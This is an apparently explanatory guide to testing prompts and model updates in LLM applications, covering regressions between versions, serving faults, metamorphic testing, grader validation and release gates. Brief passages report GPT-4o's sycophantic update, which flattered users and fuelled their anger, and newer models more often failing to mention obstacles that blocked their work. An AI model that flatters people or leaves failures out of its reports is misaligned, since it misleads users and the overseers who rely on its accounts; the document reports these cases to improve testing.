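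The programming result mostly reflects output format. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the output invalid as a program. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, GPT-4's success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. The programs had improved, but any application that ran the unprocessed output would have broken. A few lines of code in the harness could have removed the marks.

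Format also made one improvement look larger than it was. An agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions gave the exact right answer 1.2% of the time with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In one example the researchers examined, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form the agent's code couldn't read.

The prime-number result is harder to interpret because the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing and that the update had only changed which answer the model usually gave.

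Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the March version still scored 84%, whereas a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%. Both results can be right because the composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, but roughly 95% of the composites in that range have such a factor, and a number like 16,450 is easy to recognise as composite. The June version had also stopped reasoning step by step, although the prompt asked it to, and its average answer was four characters long, down from 638.

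Other results in the study are less open to these objections. On medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the change between versions.

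Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which mostly come from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which later and cheaper training can alter. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but they agreed that a change in behaviour can break an application just as badly. Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, and thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem for anyone trying to build dependable software on it.

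### Updates that help one prompt and hurt another

Ma and colleagues tested five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, on labelling texts as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed description of toxicity, and a short instruction with two examples. They treated every move from an older model to a newer one as an update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update.

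In 55% of the updates, accuracy rose with some prompts and fell with others. One of these was the 2023 switch for users of the general name gpt-3.5-turbo. On comments from the web, it lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction and raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with the prompt with examples. The detailed prompt had been the best on those comments for four models in a row, but on the newest model it was nearly nine points behind the prompt with examples.

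Across all updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. One update raised a prompt's accuracy by 7.7 points but made 1.8% of the previously correct labels wrong. Checking for unstable answers before updating would have missed most regressions, because 63.8% of them occurred on texts that got the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

The accuracy figures for the web comments should be interpreted with care, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on these comments by 11.8% on average and lowered it by 16.8% on discussions from GitHub, where 43% of the sample was toxic. Both changes would occur if the newer model flagged fewer texts as toxic.

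Separating the results by type of text shows where a new model version performs worse. In the GitHub sample, toxic discussions accounted for 90% of the regressions. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases, because a total score is too coarse and individual labels change too often to treat each change as a warning.

### Regression rates in recent models

The same pattern appears in models from 2026. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions from six families. Each model read a search query and a passage and graded from 0 to 3 how well the passage answered the query. A grade counted as correct if it matched a human assessor's.

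The table shows results with the simpler of their two prompts. The accuracies are averages over two test sets, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Update | Accuracy before and after | Right before, wrong after (share of all cases) | Share of previously correct cases that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% → 37% | 28.0% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59% → 46% | 22.6% | 38% |
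| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% → 38% | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% → 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | 43% → 50% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 48% → 49% | 2.3% | 5% |

The 28.0% must be a share of all cases, not of the older model's correct judgements, as Yu and colleagues describe it. If GPT-5 mini had misjudged only 28% of the cases that GPT-4o mini got right, accuracy would have fallen by at most 16 points, but it fell by 21.

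Llama 3.1 was much more accurate than Llama 3 but failed on more than a quarter of the cases that Llama 3 got right. The smallest change, 2.3%, came between two of the four Gemini versions that Google released within three and a half months, which suggests that small updates are safer. But this is only one model family, and the researchers checked only total scores for random variation. Individual grades may change between runs even when the total is stable, so part of the 2.3% could be noise.

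The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. With the second prompt, the model judged whether a passage answered each of several prepared questions, and these judgements determined the grade. Moving to GPT-5 mini lowered accuracy by 21 points with the first prompt but raised it slightly with the second, and the share of regressions was 11.5% with the second prompt, compared with 28.0% with the first. But with Gemini 2.5 and 3.5 Flash, the second prompt had more regressions than the first (11.5% against 4.8%), so breaking a task into steps does not always reduce regressions.

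To find out why cases regressed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. With the simple prompt, the most common fault (31.3%) was giving too much weight to one detail of the passage. With the second prompt, 18.3% of the regressions had sound reasoning but a grade that contradicted it. These categories are one model's interpretation of another's written reasoning, which may not show how the second model reached its grade.

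Grading passages is a demanding test of stability because people can reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves a 2 or a 3, and a change of one grade counts as a regression. The regression rates would probably be lower for questions of fact. They are most relevant to developers who use a model as a grader, because updating the grader can change an application's scores even if the application's answers stay the same.

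A newer model can also do worse on qualities that correctness tests don't measure. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared programs written by different models and found that GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on missing imports, where a program lacks the lines that load the libraries it needs.

### Predicting which cases will break

If a developer could tell in advance which requests an update would break, she could check only those. Sheng and Lu tried to predict this for updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters, on multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 answered "howler monkey".

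Researchers tested two kinds of warning sign: uncertainty, such as a low probability for the answer the model gave, and disagreement between the versions, measured by differences in the probabilities they assigned to the same text or in their internal representations of it. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and on code, differences in the text probabilities most often improved the prediction. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat using the best one alone.

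The programming results come from only 10 to 40 regressions for each update and benchmark. The method also needs probabilities and internal states that closed commercial models don't expose. The travel adviser's developer therefore has no easy way to choose which requests to recheck, and has to run the whole evaluation set on the new version.

A much smaller test suggests examining structured output first. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models by hand, with three to five runs each. Login and database query functions stayed stable, while tasks that required structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra fields. Either change would break a harness built for the old form.

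One of Sonnet 4's database functions passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of an unannounced change in the provider's systems. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since a function that fails 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row about one time in three. The researchers also used Anthropic's chat website, which adds its own system prompt and doesn't identify the exact model version.

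### Changes in the serving system

A provider's systems sometimes change silently. In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One was the routing fault that affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another was a wrong setting on some servers that corrupted the output (InfoQ, 2025). The third made the system choose worse responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

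Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, explained that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had deployed fixes for all the faults by 12 September. Pinning a model version would not have protected users, because the model itself had not changed.

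*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a study by outside researchers, looked for such changes by checking 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Each check requested a single token and the probabilities from which it was chosen, and the study compared each day's samples with the next day's to find lasting differences. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total.

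Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. The company that hosts such a model can still change how it runs, though users might expect it to stay the same. Nebius AI, one of the hosts, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but would not discuss the suspected ones. Without confirmation from the hosts, some of the 37 may be false alarms.

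*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheaper method that doesn't need the probabilities. It searches for inputs where two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model then alters how often each one appears. Regular checks with these inputs cost about a thirtieth as much as those using comparable methods. Detecting a change doesn't show whether the travel adviser's answers are worse, so the developer would still have to run her stored requests.

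### An update that passed its tests

A provider can test a new version extensively and still release a bad one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

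The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's stored evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the testers' impression was the only evidence against the favourable results, and the company launched the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

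OpenAI now considers the launch a mistake and has promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The case is good evidence that people reading outputs can find a problem nobody has written a test for. It doesn't show how much weight testers' impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well.

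A developer can sometimes correct a new version's behaviour through the prompt, as OpenAI did with its most recent release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

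Codex's users get those instructions automatically, but developers of other applications have to write their own. For example, if the travel adviser's weather lookup fails, a new model version might deliver the plan without mentioning the failure. The developer may need to add an instruction to report failed lookups, even if the old version reported them without one.

### Pinning or upgrading

Pinning lets the developer choose when to change model versions, which is particularly useful if she has no evaluation set and would have trouble noticing regressions. But two months' notice of a retirement, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives her little time to build an evaluation set.

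A lower price is often a reason to upgrade sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026). But a cheaper version can come with new restrictions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's stricter safeguards may interfere with some legitimate security testing.

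Whether an upgrade is worthwhile depends on which cases it breaks. In the example with 1,000 requests, the new version repairs 70 and breaks 40. If every failure does equal harm, customers are better off. But suppose the 40 are all wrong answers about visas and the 70 are plans that were slightly too long. The upgrade then does more harm than good if a wrong visa answer is more than 1.75 times as bad as a long plan, and a wrong visa answer is surely much worse than that.

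The developer can often avoid this choice by revising the prompt for the new version, starting with the requirements she left unstated, since updates tend to disturb those most. She then has to test the new prompt and the new version together. She should also keep the old prompt with the old version, because each prompt may work badly with the other version.

Going back to an older version can also break many cases that worked. When Yu and colleagues reversed the Llama update, 21.8% of all cases went from right to wrong, compared with 6.7% for the upgrade. A developer who goes back to save money, or because of a few complaints, may therefore lose more correct answers than she regains.

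If the provider still offers both model versions, the developer can divide requests between them. Sheng and Lu tried sending the cases most at risk of regression back to the old model. For the travel adviser, a simple rule could send visa questions to the old version and everything else to the new one. She would have to test two combinations of prompt and model, and the arrangement would last only until the provider retired the old version.

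## Building automated checks for prompt behaviour

If the travel adviser's developer runs forty stored requests five times each after every change of prompt or model version, she has 200 answers to read each time. She will soon stop reading them all, so she needs automated checks. Public projects rarely have such checks for their prompts. Deciding what counts as a failure usually takes longer than writing the code for a check, and so does finding out whether the check recognises failures.

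### From bad answers to requirements

She starts by collecting about 100 answers to a realistic sample of requests, along with the full conversations and any tool results. She marks each answer as acceptable or not, notes what is wrong with the bad ones, and groups the notes. In this invented case, eight plans have the wrong number of days, six give visa advice that contradicts the answer to a nearly identical request, and eleven include something unsuitable for a child in the party. She turns each group into a requirement and chooses an oracle for it.

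| Requirement | Oracle | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The plan has as many days as the customer asked for | Code that counts the days | Five days for a seven-day request |
| Visa advice doesn't depend on how the customer words the request | Code that compares the answers to related requests | A visa for "seven days" in China but none for "one week" |
| Every activity suits the youngest traveller | Model grader that reads the whole conversation | A four-hour hike with a toddler |

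Finally, she tests each oracle on answers that she has labelled herself but did not use when writing the check.

Some of the faults a developer notes on a first reading may not be real. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In their largest batch, one reviewer proposed 147 faults and another tried to refute them, leaving 85. The researchers also recorded a pattern only if it recurred across several conversations, which stops a developer from writing a check for every oddity.

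Because answers vary between runs, each requirement also needs a rule for combining the verdicts from several runs. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, suggest that a strict requirement, such as a fixed format, should fail if any run violates it, while a softer one, such as politeness, could pass if most runs meet it. None of the three popular open-source testing tools they examined could combine repeated runs of one input into a single verdict.

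### Criteria that change during grading

Reading answers can also change the developer's mind about what she wants. Suppose she marks a plan for a family with a toddler as a failure because it includes a museum. Twenty answers later, she reads a plan with a museum that has a playroom and decides the problem with the first plan was that the visit lasted three hours. The reason for her earlier label no longer matches her requirement.

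Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They observed it among nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building checks. A model suggests criteria, and the user edits them. A model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or grader prompts, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match these marks, based on the share of bad outputs they reject and the share of good outputs they wrongly reject.

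The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise the criteria. Some went back and changed earlier grades. This happened even when they graded some outputs before writing any criteria. The study had only nine participants, working on a task the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show how much criteria shift over months of real work. But some criteria depended on the particular outputs people saw, so a new model version that fails in new ways will probably raise new questions about what to check. The developer should therefore relabel old answers whenever she changes a requirement, or she will test the oracle against requirements she no longer uses.

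Labels can also be wrong because the person labelling missed something. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found 15 with defects and the other found nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

### What each kind of check can establish

The checks that need the fewest resources test the harness with a simulated model, a kind of test double. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. The harness records a *trace*, a log of every operation between the user's message and the reply, including model calls and tool calls. The test compares the trace with the expected behaviour. For the travel adviser, the simulated model could request a weather lookup that the test forces to fail. The test would pass if the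 trace showed a second attempt and an error message sent back to the model. It would not check whether the real model would tell the customer about the failure.

Rules in code can check real outputs. The rule for the number of days takes a few lines if the plan is in structured output, and it gives the same result every time for the same plan. But it only counts days, so a plan with seven identical days passes. Code also works poorly for evaluating open-ended text. If a prompt asks a model to rewrite a paragraph more clearly, a rule could check that all the names are still there, but not that the paragraph is clearer.

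Comparing the outputs for related inputs is called *metamorphic testing*. If *f*(*x*) is the answer to request *x*, a relation has the form

*Rᵢ*(*x₁*, *x₂*) ⇒ *Rₒ*(*f*(*x₁*), *f*(*x₂*)).

A metamorphic relation requires that whenever two inputs satisfy a relation *Rᵢ*, their outputs satisfy a relation *Rₒ*. For the visa requirement, *Rᵢ* holds if two requests have the same passport, route and dates, and *Rₒ* holds if the "visa required" fields match. The developer doesn't need to know the entry rules to find a contradiction, so she can run the check on thousands of unlabelled requests.

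But an adviser that told every customer to get a visa would pass. She can add a relation that requires the answers to differ. For example, adding a side trip from Beijing to Hong Kong and back must raise the number of entries into mainland China from one to two. Even then, two answers can both be wrong and still satisfy every relation.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier research and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand, and only around 60% were real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a paraphrase may change the meaning by accident and that two different outputs may both be acceptable. If the outputs are free text,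 the test also needs a measure of whether they mean the same thing, and any error in that measure becomes an error in the oracle. A test that compares a yes-or-no visa field doesn't need this measure.

A reference answer can establish that an output is correct, as long as the reference itself is correct. An expert could write the right visa answer for each of the forty stored requests and date it, because entry rules change. A whole itinerary has no single right answer, so a person or a model grader has to check the requirement about the youngest traveller.

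### Generating tests from the prompt

A model can write many of the test inputs. PromptPex, a tool by Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, revised in 2026, takes a prompt and works in five steps:

1. GPT-5 extracts a description of valid inputs from the prompt.
2. It extracts rules that every output must follow, such as "return only the part of speech tag".
3. It writes the opposite of each rule, for example that the output must include an explanation.
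4. It writes valid inputs for each rule and each opposite. The opposites encourage inputs that tempt a model to break the rule, such as a sentence in which "play" could be a noun or a verb.
5. The application runs on these inputs, and a grader (o4-mini) decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues compared PromptPex's tests with tests that GPT-5 wrote directly from the same 22 prompts. They ran both sets on four models, from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. PromptPex's tests produced more rule-breaking outputs on all four, with the largest advantage on gpt-oss, the strongest model. Tests based on the opposites of rules found more violations than tests based on the rules themselves. However, the researchers ran each test only once per model and relied on the grader to identify violations, so random failures and false alarms also counted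 as violations found.

PromptPex checks whether an output complies with the prompt, not whether it is correct. If the travel adviser's prompt doesn't mention visas, PromptPex has no visa rule to extract or test, and its grader will accept an answer without a visa reminder. The developer may still notice some gaps by reading the extracted rules. About 11% of the rules had no basis in the prompt, and in one case GPT-5 had added rules to settle questions that the prompt left open. But she can only find a gap this way if the model happens to add a rule about it. PromptPex also doesn't handle conversations, so it wouldn't test what happens when a customer mentions a toddler in the second message.

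### How closely graders agree with people

The grader for the third requirement is a model with its own prompt. It receives the conversation, the plan, the requirement and perhaps a few labelled examples, and returns "pass", "fail" or "cannot decide". To validate it, the developer compares its verdicts with her own. Suppose they both label 100 answers, with these invented results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
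|---|---|---|
| Developer passes | 85 | 5 |
| Developer fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90% of the answers, but the grader missed half of the bad ones. The agreement looks high because most answers are good. If two people each passed 90% of the answers at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With observed agreement *pₒ* and chance agreement *pₑ*,

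κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A grader that passed everything would also agree with the developer on 90 answers, but its kappa would be 0. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a real grader that agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses from recent models but had labelled every response faithful, including the three inaccurate ones.

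*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where graders choose the better of two answers, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49. For every grader, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Chance agreement doesn't explain all of this gap, because the raw figures leave out pairs that people judged to be ties.

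Results on one benchmark poorly predicted results on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.88.

Graders can come close to human agreement on well-defined tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a grader judged whether responses violated a written rule, and kappa was 0.71 between the grader and people and 0.76 between people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that agreement between its graders and experts was within the range of agreement among the experts. A review of medical applications, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies.

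A grader can perform well on average across several requirements and still be unreliable on one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) combined three models by majority vote to grade replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across individual criteria. The travel adviser's developer therefore has to validate her grader separately for each requirement.

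### Biases in graders

Some graders favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair grader would choose the first position about as often as the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away and Qwen 3 8B 19.2. Flash and Qwen also gave highly repeatable verdicts, with a reliability above 0.95 between runs. Rerunning a grader therefore can't reveal this bias, but swapping the answers can. The bias doesn't apply to a grader that judges one travel plan at a time.

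Studies disagree on whether graders favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its graders favoured longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. The two studies measured the bias differently, which may explain the conflict. A developer can test for length bias by adding harmless filler to some labelled plans and checking whether the verdicts change. *Judging the Judges* also tested whether graders favour answers from their own model family, and the results varied by model.

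### Graders without the right evidence or connections

Zhang and colleagues found that the automated checks on the coffee brand's ordering agent missed most of its problems. In one batch, the checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that human review had found. In a batch of 100 conversations, they caught none of 23 defects. Most of the missed problems involved several messages, such as items appearing in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered.

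The grader had detected many of these faults. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, but the grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes caused a test to fail, because the company had set tests to fail only for crashes and violations of fixed rules, regardless of the grader's scores.

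The low detection rate therefore reflects this set-up more than graders in general. The test conversations were also artificial and contained an unusually large share of multi-message problems. But the faults in the set-up would be easy to repeat. If the travel adviser's grader reads only the final plan, it can't take the toddler into account, and its verdict has no effect on the test result unless someone connects the two.

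A grader can also lack evidence because of a bug in the harness. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, studied a system that turned 30 recorded agent runs into text for graders. The system left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps being assessed were blank. Its checks still passed because they confirmed that the text files hadn't changed since they were created, and the files had been incomplete from the start.

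Five graders received the blank steps. Claude Opus 5 declined to judge any of the 26 blank steps that had contained an error in the original run. GPT-5.6 Luna marked 20 of those 26 steps as errors, but it also marked 22 of the 27 blank steps that had been correct. When the researchers restored the missing calls, Opus 5 identified 20 of 30 faulty steps, up from two. The graders ran with different settings, so this isn't a fair comparison of models, but it shows that a grader can give a confident verdict when it has nothing to judge.

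The developer can guard against this by having code compare the grader's input with the original record. She can also delete the plan from a test case and confirm that the grader answers "cannot decide".

### Correcting a pass rate

Even a well-informed grader makes mistakes, and these distort the pass rate. Let *sensitivity* be the share of good answers that the grader passes and *specificity* the share of bad answers that it fails. (A complete oracle has a sensitivity of 1 and a sound one has a specificity of 1.) If the true share of good answers is θ, the grader passes a share

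*q* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives a standard correction from medical screening, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model graders:

θ = (*q* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the travel adviser's grader passes 88% of plans, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate is (0.88 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.68/0.75, or about 0.91. The uncorrected score is too low because the grader wrongly rejects more plans than it wrongly passes. If only 60% of plans were good, the same grader would pass 65%, and the score would be too high. The grader's errors also shrink differences between scores, so a real improvement of ten percentage points appears as 7.5.

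The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers she has labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 graded plans and 100 labelled ones (79 good and 21 bad), Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 97%. If she instead labelled 100 randomly chosen plans and found 91 good, the interval would be about 85% to 97% without a grader. Lee and colleagues likewise found that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven graders gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini did give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

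After the next prompt edit, the developer can reuse the labels by grading 1,000 new plans and applying the same correction, without labelling any of them. The correction remains valid if the share of good plans changes, but only if the grader is as accurate on the new plans as on the old ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes the same assumption when it estimates a grader's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 pairs of review comments and applies them to 65,704 pairs. The assumption could fail if a new model version writes plans whose faults are harder to spot, so the developer still needs to label some new plans.

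*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, with sensitivity and specificity that add up to little more than 1. If they add up to 1.1, an error of one point in *q* moves the result by ten points. If the grader passes everything, as the ordering agent's checks did in one batch, the formula gives a true pass rate of 100% or more, however many failures there were.

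### Testing the oracle

Checks written in code can be wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault while testing agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers by changing records in a database. The scoring function produces the expected records by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's harness scored each session again after the session had ended, so the second scoring compared the reference solution with itself.

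The agents appeared to succeed in 94.3% of 4,320 sessions. When Chen replayed their recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. The fault arose from combining two programs that each looked reasonable. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it never reads the database again after scoring.

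Chen's remedy is to test the oracle on cases with known answers. A session in which the agent does nothing must fail, while the reference solution and a correct reply with an accepted alternative spelling must pass. Other tests check that scoring a session twice gives the same verdict and leaves the database unchanged. When Chen inserted faults into scoring functions, these tests caught 54 of 57 detectable variants.

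The travel adviser's developer can do the same with a few stored plans. A plan with a four-hour hike for a toddler must fail, but the same plan must pass if it leaves out the hike or mentions it only to advise against it. For the day count, a correct plan in German must pass even though its headings use "Tag" instead of "Day". She should rerun these cases whenever she changes a check or the grader's model version.

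### Do products with such checks fail less often?

There is little direct evidence that teams with automated checks ship more reliable products. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents. Testing made up the largest share of the work, and controlled evaluations were common, but there was less evidence from real engineering projects or long-running products. Kohl and colleagues report that their tests ran automatically and helped engineers find the causes of faults faster. They also cite a review of ordinary test automation that found few publications with exact figures for its benefits, so the gap isn't limited to language models.

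The studies of metamorphic testing and PromptPex show that automated checks can find faults, but they didn't follow any product to see whether its customers then encountered fewer faults. Comparing teams that have checks with teams that don't would be difficult, because careful teams are more likely to build checks and their software may also be more reliable for other reasons. Teams with checks will also record more of their own failures, so a fair comparison would need an outsider to count every team's failures in the same way.

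## Deciding whether a changed prompt or model can be released

Suppose the travel adviser's developer notices that her line telling it to ask for the traveller's passport conflicts with the line telling it to give a full plan without questions. She proposes to replace both with one line: "Ask one question first if the answer would change the visa advice. Otherwise give a full plan straight away." The new line reads better, but she still has to decide whether to release it to her customers.

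For each version she is comparing, she first records the full text the model receives, the model version, the settings and the harness. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends also keeping any documents the harness fetched and the latest evaluation scores. It advises changing one thing at a time. If a new model version is also due, she should run it with the old prompt first, or she won't know which change caused a fault.

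She then runs both versions on the same cases on the same day. The old prompt's stored score is less reliable than a new run, because the provider may have changed something since, and she may have chosen that prompt because of a lucky score. The test also has to use the build that customers will get. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic missed the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 partly because its own staff were using different builds.

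### Why "every test must pass" fails

Teams working on ordinary software often release a change only if every test passes. This works because sound code normally passes its tests every time. Suppose the travel adviser has 100 independent checks, and a sound version fails each one by chance 1% of the time. It passes all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the same rule would reject it in 63% of runs.

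Rerunning the checks until they all pass can also let a faulty version through, so the developer needs to decide in advance how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. The table compares three such rules for a sound version and for one with a new fault that makes a single check fail in 30% of runs.

| A check fails if | Sound version blocked | Faulty check caught | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
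| its only run fails | 63% | 30% | 100 |
| at least 2 of 3 runs fail | 3% | 22% | 300 |
| at least 3 of 10 runs fail | 1% | 62% | 1,000 |

Three runs eliminate most false alarms but make the fault slightly harder to catch. Ten runs do better on both counts but cost ten times as much as one.

The same money is often better spent counting how often each requirement fails across many different requests. Suppose a sound version of a travel adviser omits a needed visa reminder in 1% of plans, and the developer allows five omissions in 200 plans. The sound version exceeds that limit less than 2% of the time, while a version that omits the reminder in 5% of plans exceeds it about 94% of the time. With 20 such requirements, however, a sound version would exceed at least one limit in about 28% of releases. Exceeding a limit is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as an automatic reason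 to reject the release.

Some failures are too serious to accept even once, such as telling a traveller who needs a visa that she doesn't. Badagi and colleagues call the requirement to avoid such a failure a mandatory gate, because good scores elsewhere can't make up for failing it. One such failure should stop the release once a person has checked that it is real. But even 200 answers without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

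In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) used fixed thresholds to decide whether to promote new versions of a marketing analytics assistant that had no outside customers yet. The system promoted a version that met all five thresholds, including 80% for completed tasks, 95% for safety tests and 80% for citing evidence where needed. It held a version for human review if it narrowly missed a threshold, and rejected it if any score was below 70% of the threshold. In 38 test runs over four weeks, the system promoted 36 versions, held none for review and rejected two, both in the first two runs, when only half of the relevant answers cited evidence.

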